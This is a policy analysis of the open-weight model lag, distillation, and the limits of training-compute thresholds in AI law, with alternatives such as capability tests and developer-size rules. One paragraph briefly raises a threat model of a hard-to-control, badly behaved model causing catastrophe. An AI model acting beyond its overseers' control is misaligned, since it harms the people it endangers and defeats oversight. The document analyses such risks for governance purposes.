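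The newest figures are more consistent with open-weight models trailing closed ones by a steady margin than with them catching up. On December 3, 2026, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days behind. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives the gap on the Artificial Analysis index as 11 to 12 points, compared with 3 points for K3 in July. Artificial Analysis has changed the tests in its index before, so the two gaps may not be comparable. If they are, closed developers have widened their lead since July.

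### Making up for ten times less compute

A lag of a few months is surprisingly short for developers with so little compute. If each year training compute at the frontier grows 4.2-fold and methods improve tenfold (Ho's best guess), the leaders' effective compute grows 42-fold a year. A developer four months behind would then have about 3.5 times less effective compute, and one six months behind would have 6.5 times less. The difference in actual compute is bigger. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) combined.

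In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho asks whether a developer can make up for a tenfold disadvantage by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on their models' outputs. Each of these approaches closes the gap only if it helps the poorer developer more than the richer one.

He doubts that inventing does. A shortage of compute can push a team to be more efficient, and DeepSeek has produced several good ideas, as has Moonshot, whose K3 model uses a technique that matches a standard design with 20% less training compute. But testing ideas also takes compute, and some innovations save more compute in larger training runs. The leading labs can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models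 all came from OpenAI and Google.

Copying an existing system works better. AlphaFold 2 is Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team that knew only its general design came fairly close to matching it, scoring about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy against AlphaFold 2's 90%. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, and DeepSeek's R1 may have taken a tenth of o1's training compute, though the figure for o1 is a guess.

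Even a developer who learns a new method on the day of its release still has to train a model, which might take three months, while the leaders continue to make progress. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on final runs, so they evidently can't copy everything they need. The leaders can also copy from MiniMax and Zhipu, especially when those companies publish their models.

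### What distillation can transfer

Distillation is the method that most clearly favors developers who are trying to catch up. In the strict sense, a smaller model learns from the probabilities that a stronger "teacher" model assigns to every possible next token. Outsiders usually see only the teacher's finished text, and the term now also covers training on that text.

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The table gives their scores on AIME (a mathematics competition), MATH (a set of competition-style problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions):

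| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7B model scores nearly as high as R1 on MATH but almost a third lower on GPQA, which requires much more scientific knowledge. The 1.5B model scores only a little higher on GPQA than the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

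The training data came to about 4 billion tokens. By the usual rule, one pass over them with the 14B model takes 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP, or about $600 at DeepSeek-V3's price. But Epoch AI estimates that training the starting model, Qwen2.5-14B, took 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, 40% of R1's total. Distillation was cheap because Alibaba had already paid to train Qwen2.5-14B and given it away.

Ho thinks distillation may cut the compute needed for a wide range of abilities several-fold, though he calls the evidence patchy. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens. People comparing answers from GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-5 mini preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time, but the mini models do worse at recalling facts. Ho would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad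 abilities.

A developer can also prevent distillation by keeping its best model private or selling it only to chosen customers. Even with distillation, a follower still needs its own compute, because learning to reason in many different settings usually takes large-scale trial and error. Ho concludes that distillation narrows a tenfold gap several times over but probably doesn't close it.

### The dispute over distillation

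Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges. At perhaps 10,000 tokens each, that would be 100 billion tokens, or 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distill R1.

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies also accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

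Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026), an unnamed US official said the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Ho's estimate is too rough to settle this. If distillation gives a threefold saving, it explains about half of a tenfold gap on a logarithmic scale, which could make it the main reason or one of several. It can't be the only reason, because a company that only distills would not have trained a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

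The third premise therefore holds, but for fewer actors than the erosion argument implies. A company with tens of millions of dollars, a skilled team and access to other developers' models can come within a few months of the frontier. A university group can do so only if someone gives it the weights, in which case the cost of training is no longer a barrier because the group doesn't have to train anything.

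### How long an ability stays rare

The case for relative ability starts from the model of Pilz and colleagues, in which the largest spenders usually discover a dangerous ability first. They can then test for it, warn the government and use their own models to build defenses before anyone else catches up. Gundlach and colleagues call this period a "governance window". It would be longer if a safety-minded developer invested heavily and got further ahead, though that would also concentrate power.

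A developer's lead over open-weight models begins before it releases its own model. Cloutier and colleagues count 218 days between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. They suppose that Anthropic finished its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the release of Fable 5. Kimi K3 followed about five weeks after that release. If K3's benchmark scores are taken at face value, Anthropic had such abilities for about five months before an open-weight developer matched them. If K3 had followed after the usual lag of four to six months, Anthropic's lead would have been eight to ten months.

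That is enough time to fix a lot of software, but not to pass most laws. The gap may also differ from one ability to another. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* presents K3's arrival ten weeks later as a sign of how fast such a lead can shrink, but it cites only general benchmarks, which don't measure how good K3 is at breaking into computers.

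The opposing view is that some harms need only a fixed level of ability. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a model that can guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon. Once a model can do that reliably, improving it adds little to the danger, and a better model in someone else's hands does little to reduce it. If the cost of reaching that level keeps falling, more people will have this ability, and a lead of any length will only delay the problem.

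A fixed level of AI capability is much more likely to stay dangerous if defenders can't change its target. They can repair software before a weaker model attacks it, but they can't update human bodies in the same way. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein model could easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. They recommend controls on later steps in making a weapon, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which work no matter whose model the attacker used.

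The developers that spend the most may not be the first to build models with some dangerous abilities. The first AlphaFold took about 10^20 FLOP to train, according to Pilz and colleagues, a thousandth or less of what GPT-3 needed. At DeepSeek-V3's price per FLOP, that much compute would cost about $170. If a specialized biological model trained with so little compute turned out to be dangerous, there would be no period in which only a few large companies could build it.

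Compute also limits how many copies of a model an attacker can run. An attacker with one rented server can run far fewer than a large developer that uses a whole data center for defense. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that even Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after announcing K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Compute still limits what a small group can do with a powerful model when the harm depends on volume, as in fraud or mass hacking, but it doesn't offer the same protection against someone who needs only a single working recipe.

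An ability can also be dangerous because the model itself is hard to control. A careful developer might decide not to use such a model, but as costs fell, others could still train one. Fogelson and colleagues point out that the outcome then depends on whether one badly behaved model is enough to cause a catastrophe or whether many well-behaved models can contain it. If one is enough, every additional developer adds to the risk, and the leaders' head start helps only if they use it to learn how to make such models safe and then get everyone else to make theirs safe too.

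## Compute thresholds in law and what they catch

Lawmakers in the EU, California and New York have tied their strictest duties for AI developers to training compute. Developers who train a model with more than a set number of FLOP have to test it or report on it, and those below the threshold are mostly exempt. The fifth premise of the erosion argument, that the levers reach only those who use a lot of compute, is therefore true of these laws by design. It is less clear whether the models above the threshold are still the ones lawmakers meant to cover.

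### What each threshold triggers

| Rule | Line | Duties above the line | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Similar to California's | Takes effect in January 2027 |
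| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP | Tell the government about training plans, security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |

Under the EU's AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task, must document the model and publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines give 10^23 FLOP as the rough threshold at which a model that generates text, speech, images or video counts as general-purpose. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the duties in the table also apply.

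The presumption can be wrong in either direction, and the Act provides ways to correct it. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing such a risk, using criteria such as its benchmark scores and number of users.

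California's SB 53 has neither exception. It defines a "frontier model" as any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's. One remaining difference is New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Illinois has since become the third state to enact a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

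President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a second, lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Its drafters evidently thought that a specialized model could be dangerous with a thousandth of the training compute. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office.

### What goes into the count

The EU count covers more than the main training run. A recital to the Act includes all activities meant to improve the model before its release, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training text that another model writes). Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider can estimate the compute from the model's size and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. The estimate must be accurate to within 30%, which is reasonable to ask of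 a company that knows how fully it used its chips, but outsiders often can't come close to that accuracy.

Someone who modifies another company's model becomes responsible for the result only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If nobody knows the original figure for a systemic-risk model, the guidelines use a third of 10^25 FLOP instead, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about as much as DeepSeek-V3's entire training run took. Very few people who adapt a model will use close to that much.

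California counts the compute used for the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. It excludes the compute used for the research behind a model. If OpenAI's final runs take about a tenth of its R&D compute, as Denain and Wu estimated, only that tenth counts under the law. This makes sense for a measure of what one model can do, but the legal figure is a poor guide to how much compute a newcomer would need to develop a comparable model.

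An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, set a separate compute threshold for fine-tuning. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have counted as a new covered model, while a smaller modification would have counted only as a derivative of the original. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

### The proposals in Congress

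Congress has not enacted a compute threshold. The most detailed proposal is in the House's *FRONTIER Act*, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and includes compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in almost the same words as California's law.

Above the compute threshold, a developer's duties depend on its revenue and spending. Any developer of a frontier model would have to publish a report when it releases one. A developer that had taken in more than $50 million over the past three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit. Developers with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have a third set of duties, including an assessment by a licensed outside organization. *Congress moves at tech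 pace*, a LessWrong post on the bill, puts roughly five companies in that top group.

Trahan has since revised the bill, without Obernolte's formal support. Two rival proposals appeared in early December: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the powers the three would create but gives no compute figure for any of them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. MONITOR would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

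SAFE would also let the government require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to developing them. Compute is the most obvious input to limit, so a FLOP count could cap what a developer may train as well as decide who has to file a report.

The choice between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP is already contentious. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reported that in October 2026 the investor David Sacks attacked a draft bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, for treating every model above 10^25 FLOP as frontier. He predicted that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. At DeepSeek-V3's price per FLOP, a run of 10^25 costs about $17 million and one of 10^26 about $170 million. Many start-ups can raise $17 million, so Sacks has a point that the lower threshold could cover them. Whether covering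 them would be a mistake depends on what their models can do.

### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend such lines as a first filter. Their argument has roughly this form:

1. Models trained with more compute can generally do more, and can therefore do more harm.
2. A developer can estimate the compute before training starts, and a regulator can check it afterward.
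3. It is hard to get under the line without ending up with a weaker model.
4. Only well-funded developers cross it, so the duties fall on companies that can afford them.

So regulators should use compute to choose which models to examine, and use the examination to decide what precautions a model needs.

A model's compute figure costs almost nothing to produce and is available earlier than test results, which regulators can't get until the model exists. Testing every model would also be expensive. Regulators can therefore use a compute threshold without believing that a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP is dangerous and one at 0.9 × 10^25 is safe.

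Missing a dangerous model is a more serious mistake for a filter than catching a harmless one, because the examination that was supposed to find the danger never happens. Catching a harmless model only leads to some unnecessary testing. The argument therefore needs dangerous models to be missed rarely. That depends mostly on premise 3, which becomes harder to defend as compute requirements fall, because a developer with better methods can train an equally capable model while staying below the threshold.

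### Hooker's case against

Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, made the opposite case in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024):

1. A fixed line works only if risk rises with training compute in a stable way.
2. The relationship isn't stable. Small models keep overtaking older and larger ones, and many gains come after training or when someone uses the model.
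3. Nobody can predict which abilities will appear at a given amount of compute, so no evidence supports one number over another.

She concluded that the thresholds governments had chosen were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk.

GPT-3 gives the third premise some support. During its development, models could hardly do arithmetic until about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when their scores jumped well above chance. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* uses this example to show why larger models deserve scrutiny, since they may have unexpected abilities. But the jump came at one five-hundredth of the EU's threshold. Unexpected abilities can appear at any scale, including scales that no law covers.

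Evidence from Mertens and colleagues suggests that each side is right about a different task. Compute explained most of the performance of the best models, so a compute threshold is a good way to identify frontier models. It is unreliable for finding every model with a particular capability, because efficiency mattered much more at lower levels of ability.

Heim and Koessler focus mainly on the first task. Regulators need to look at the largest runs if the danger comes from abilities nobody has seen yet, and counting FLOP will usually identify those runs. Hooker's objection is much harder to answer when an ability stays dangerous after it becomes common. But she didn't want governments to ignore compute altogether. Her proposals included thresholds that change over time and measures that combine compute with other signs of risk.

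### More models cross a fixed line

As developers increase their training runs, more of them cross any fixed compute threshold. If training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute crosses the threshold 1.6 years after the leader, and one with a hundredth crosses it after 3.2 years, by which time the threshold no longer separates the frontier from the rest.

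Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, a little over two years after GPT-4 became the first. Probably only a few, such as xAI's Grok 3, had passed 10^26. Nobody can give an exact count, because most leading developers don't publish their training compute. Both counts should be much higher now. A developer that started from GPT-5's estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP in August 2025 and increased its training compute at the usual rate would have reached about 4.5 × 10^26 by December 2026.

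*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts a total of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (both 90% intervals). It also forecasts that each year will add more models than the year before.

For the EU, that could mean a hundred or more sets of risk assessments, many for models several years behind the best. One company often trains several of the models and can reuse its methods, which reduces the burden. But a regulator with a fixed number of staff will have less time for each model, including the few at the frontier.

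### Equally able models stay below it

As methods improve, developers can build far more capable models without crossing a fixed legal compute threshold. If methods become ten times as efficient each year, a company that stops just short of 10^25 FLOP can, after two years, get results that would have taken almost 10^27 FLOP at the start. If a tenfold improvement takes two years, the company can get results that would have taken almost 10^26 FLOP.

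DeepSeek-V3 was an early example of a capable model trained with less compute than the EU's threshold. Its training took 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the threshold, so the 30% margin of error doesn't affect which side it falls on. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. In DeepSeek's tests, the two models were practically even on MMLU, with DeepSeek-V3 scoring 88.5% and Llama 88.6%. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-V3 scored 59% and Llama 51%.

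The EU presumes that the Llama model poses a systemic risk but doesn't presume the same of DeepSeek-V3. Unless the two models differ in some dangerous ability that these general tests don't measure, the threshold misclassifies one of them. It wrongly excludes DeepSeek-V3 if models of this ability pose a systemic risk, and wrongly includes Llama if they don't. The Commission could correct the exclusion by designating DeepSeek-V3, but it would have to notice the model and make a case, which is work the threshold was meant to save.

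The reasoning model R1 makes the problem worse. It was comparable to OpenAI's o1, yet its total, including V3's training, still came to only about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. These are Epoch AI's estimates for several of the models in this report, with GPT-4 added:

| Model | Released | Training FLOP | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
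| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | No | No |

Kimi K2.5 is below the EU's line, although it is far more capable than the 2023 model, which is above it. GPT-5 was among the best models in the world when it came out, but if the estimate is right, it is below California's higher line of 10^26 and isn't a frontier model under the state's definition. OpenAI would still be a frontier developer there if any of its other models had passed that line, as the larger GPT-4.5 probably did. But it would have to report on a new model only if that model was itself above the line.

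### Compute that the count leaves out

In a 2025 analysis written with Google DeepMind staff, Epoch AI argued that training FLOPs are not all equally useful and that not every law counts all of them. The cases so far would arise even if both claims were false. Epoch AI raised three issues.

Some kinds of training improve a model much more per FLOP than others. OpenAI probably built o1 by adding reasoning training to GPT-4o, which took less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. At its highest effort setting, o1 scored 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% against 50% on hard competition mathematics. Epoch AI thinks that using the same compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference. Part of the gain came from longer reasoning when o1 answered each question.

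DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, improved its score on a mathematics competition from about 10% to 71% through reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. The EU and California both count this compute, but they simply add it to the pre-training total. Training that produced such a large improvement therefore raises the compute counted under either law by only a fifth.

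At the time, compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. Starting from less than a tenth of pre-training compute, it would take only a few months to catch up. Its growth then has to slow, since it can't keep outpacing developers' whole compute budgets, but by that point it adds noticeably to the total. A developer who scales up reasoning training will therefore cross the thresholds eventually. The gap in the thresholds' coverage is largest for a developer who does just enough reasoning training to get most of the benefit.

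The second issue Epoch AI raises is compute that contributes to a model outside its own training run, such as compute used for synthetic data, reward models and distillation. Generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as the pre-training budget, which Epoch AI calls an extreme case. The EU counts compute used to generate synthetic data, while the Biden order did not. Counting it would rarely move a model across a threshold. Adding a quarter to DeepSeek-V3's total gives at most 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half of the EU's threshold.

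FLOP counts are also a poor measure of some newer methods. To train Kimi K2, Moonshot used models to create practice environments with tasks, tools and grading rules. Other developers use models to filter and rewrite their training text. These steps could take little compute and still improve a model a lot.

A reward model scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning so that the developer can reinforce the good ones. Building one can mean generating and grading millions of answers. Epoch AI points out that existing rules don't account for this compute, even though OpenAI researchers partly credited their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to a strong system for checking answers. The EU's wording refers to all activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities, which could arguably cover reward models, but California's wording is less clear.

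Distillation is the largest loophole in these thresholds. DistilBERT, an early example from 2019, kept 97% of the language ability of Google's BERT with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. If the same ratio held for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the copy would need 3 × 10^24 FLOP and fall below both thresholds. The ratio probably doesn't hold for a broad modern model, which has much more knowledge to transfer, but even a tenfold reduction in compute would put the copy outside California's definition.

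Counting the text that the stronger model writes wouldn't help much. R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so writing the 4 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to distill it took about 3 × 10^20 FLOP:

2 × (37 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 3 × 10^20

Discarded answers would add to this compute, but it is tiny next to a threshold of 10^25. The smaller model's ability comes from the larger model's training, but no rule in force counts that training toward the smaller model's total. New York's original bill covered a distilled model because of the model it came from, but it set a floor of $5 million in compute, thousands of times the cost of distilling R1 into the 14-billion-parameter Qwen.

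The third issue is that a finished product can do more than the model inside it. Claude Code gives Anthropic's Claude models access to files, programming tools and databases, which makes them much better at coding with no extra training. OpenAI's o3 also does substantially better on tests when it can use tools. An outside company can add such tools months after the developer files its compute estimate.

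Epoch AI's recommendations include better metrics and combining compute with direct tests of what models can do. Compute is still useful to governments because developers can calculate it in advance, outsiders can audit it, and the most capable models will probably continue to come from the biggest spenders.

### Buying ability after training

*Inference scaling* means getting better results from a finished model by using more compute on each task. The model can write a longer chain of thought before it answers, or attempt the task many times and keep the best result.

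The arithmetic of repeated attempts is simple. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 64% after 20 attempts and more than 99% after 100. Running 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens each on DeepSeek-V3 takes about 7 × 10^16 FLOP, less than a hundred-millionth of the EU's threshold.

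Making many attempts helps only if someone can recognize the successful one. An attacker trying to break into a computer can tell, because the exploit either works or it doesn't, but someone with 100 different recipes for a toxin would have to test them in a laboratory. More attempts also don't make up for an ability the model lacks. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success, it takes almost 7,000 attempts to have an even chance of succeeding once, and the true number is higher because real attempts tend to fail for the same reasons.

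Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that the EU's threshold, the Biden order and Britain's non-statutory code do not address inference. The EU does count inference that produces training data, but not inference by the people who use the model. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that an ability needing 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 in a system that makes up the difference with repeated sampling and longer reasoning. The formula suggests that the amount of training compute that inference can replace will vary greatly from task to task.

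Developers can deliberately stay under a training compute threshold. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to do this. Three involve building on a smaller existing model, by fine-tuning it, reusing its components or expanding it. In the fourth, a developer trains a model that is smaller than would normally make sense and uses more compute each time the model runs.

Inference scaling adds an expense to every task, whereas training is paid for once, so a company with millions of customers would normally prefer to train the better model. The recurring expense isn't a problem for someone who needs to succeed only once. Inference scaling therefore weakens thresholds most for rare, high-value tasks, including some of the most dangerous ones.

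### Whether lawmakers can move the line in time

Epoch AI notes that if better pre-training methods were the only problem, governments could deal with it by updating the threshold from time to time. The procedures for updating it differ a great deal.

In the EU, the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold with a delegated act, which amends details of a law without a new vote on the whole law. The AI Act requires it to do so when necessary, and lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons. Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object to the change, which they can extend by another three. Including drafting and consultation, a change might take about a year. The threshold was still 10^25 in September 2026, according to Ansari.

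California's legislature kept the power to update SB 53's definition of a developer. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology will recommend updates every year, and the legislature will have to pass a bill to adopt them. A recommendation made one January could take effect the following January at the earliest. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general adjust the definition by regulation, but lawmakers removed that provision.

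A Senate bill from September 2025 would have set a slower procedure for changing its definition. The secretary of energy could propose a new one, but both houses of Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains. Under the Biden order, by contrast, the commerce secretary could redefine the threshold without asking Congress, but a new president could also abolish it with a signature.

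The FRONTIER Act that reached the U.S. House of Representatives in July would require a new regulator to review the thresholds at least every two years and set them to cover the models that present catastrophic risk. The regulator would have to take advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency into account, but it could only raise the thresholds, even though efficiency gains are a reason to lower them.

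A delay matters because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling in the meantime. If it falls tenfold every one to two years, this is how far behind each procedure would leave the line:

| Procedure | Assumed delay | Fall in compute needed during the delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU delegated act, or a new Californian law | 1 year | 3× to 10× |
| Waiting for most of the SAFE AI Act to take effect | 1.5 years | 6× to 32× |
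| July FRONTIER Act: a two-year wait for review, then 180 days' notice | 2.5 years | 18× to 320× |

The EU's procedure could keep up with the slower rate of progress if the Commission used it about once a year. It might keep up with the faster rate if the Commission also set each new threshold low enough to allow for the next year's progress. Nothing in the Act prevents this, but these changes would turn the threshold into a different and more problematic kind of rule.

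If an ability takes 10^25 FLOP at first, the Commission would have to lower the threshold to 10^23 within two to four years to keep covering new models with that ability. Its guidelines begin to treat models as general-purpose at 10^23 FLOP, so nearly every general-purpose model would be presumed to pose systemic risk. A run of that size costs about $170,000 at DeepSeek-V3's price. Universities and small companies would be doing safety assessments for ordinary models, which Sastry and colleagues wanted to avoid when they advised governments to regulate only industrial-scale compute.

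Raising the threshold has the opposite effect. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold one order of magnitude below the largest run so far would catch a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which regulators could manage. But if the threshold rose 4.2-fold a year while methods improved tenfold every one to two years, the effective compute available to a developer just below it would grow 13-fold to 42-fold annually. The threshold would keep up with the frontier, but each dangerous ability would become achievable below it within 7 to 11 months of the leaders first achieving it.

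## Alternatives to thresholds on training compute

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed this on December 4, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the totals include reinforcement learning. A commenter there noted that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may still have exceeded 10^26, since the disclosure covers only "most" models. Even so, California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP evidently misses some very capable models.

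Governments could replace a fixed compute threshold, or supplement it, with one of these:

| Trigger | What it measures | How efficiency gains affect it | Who can check it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moving compute threshold | Training FLOP as a share of the largest run so far | It ignores them, so capable models slip below | A regulator with every large developer's records |
| Tests of dangerous ability | Whether a finished model can help with a specific harm | They make no difference to the result | Anyone with enough access to the model |
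| Size of the developer | Revenue or research spending | Leaders stay above the line, but cheaper newcomers don't reach it | Financial auditors |
| Pretraining loss | How badly the pre-trained model predicts unseen text | Gains in pre-training lower the loss, but later gains don't | Anyone who can run the pre-trained model on the test text |

A useful test case is a small lab that matches last year's best model with a tenth of the compute. If that model took 10^26 FLOP to train, the lab needs 10^25, or about $17 million at DeepSeek-V3's cost per FLOP.

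### A line that moves with the largest runs

A regulator could set the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. That would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but it would exempt the small lab. If the largest run grows 4.2-fold in a year, to 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold rises to 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The lab used less than a quarter of that. A year earlier, training a model with the same ability took ten times the threshold at the time.

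The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing even a rough ceiling is a competitive disadvantage.

A threshold that moves with the largest training run assumes that the largest runs produce the most capable models, which is no longer a safe assumption even at the frontier. A single wasteful run could raise the threshold for everyone. If Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 is right, that model alone would have put the threshold at 5 × 10^25 in 2025. Anthropic says many of its 2026 models used considerably less than 10^26 FLOP, so some of them could fall below the threshold despite being among the best available.

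### Tests of dangerous ability

A regulator could also test what a model can do instead of inferring it from compute. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes one method, threat simulation. Novices might attempt the core steps of a simulated biological attack with and without the model, while testers measure how much the model improves their success rate. Some developers already name dangerous capabilities in advance and tie the test results to decisions about development or release.

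The small lab's model should get about the same result as last year's best model, since it has the same abilities. But someone first has to know that the model exists and require the lab to test it. Full tests are too expensive to run on every model, so a regulator might use cheap public benchmarks to choose which ones to examine. That works for models that are sold or free to download, but not for models that a lab keeps to itself.

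A developer can game these tests by making little effort to bring out the model's full ability. It can also train the model to refuse the tasks that testers use. Few customers want help with pathogens, so the developer loses almost no business by doing this. If the weights are public, though, other people can remove the refusals cheaply.

Tests can also stop being informative. Developers justify releasing a model partly by showing that its risk is below some upper bound, and *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that few benchmarks can still show this. A model that fails a hard test probably lacks the ability, but one that passes every test could be slightly dangerous, extremely dangerous, or harmless in practice because the tests were too easy. A cautious regulator would have to treat all such models as dangerous, including many from small labs. The post suggests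 testing models on problems that nobody has solved, but its examples are in mathematics, and success there is weak evidence that a model can help someone make a weapon.

### Rules based on the developer's size

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating frontier AI companies instead of individual models. A company's spending on AI research and development could trigger the regulation.

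Better efficiency doesn't let the leading companies escape such a rule, because they spend the savings on more research. Anthropic would be covered however little compute it used on a particular Claude model. Unlike a duty that begins at release, the rule could also cover models that a company uses internally and hasn't released. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Anthropic had an internal model that scored 186.3 on its in-house capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model.

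The small lab would probably be exempt. If its final run accounted for 10% to 23% of its research compute, the range Denain and Wu found at three developers, its research compute would cost about $75 million to $177 million. That is well below the $1 billion of spending on AI development at which the second tier of the July FRONTIER Act starts. But a bank or retailer could cross a spending threshold with AI systems that pose no unusual danger.

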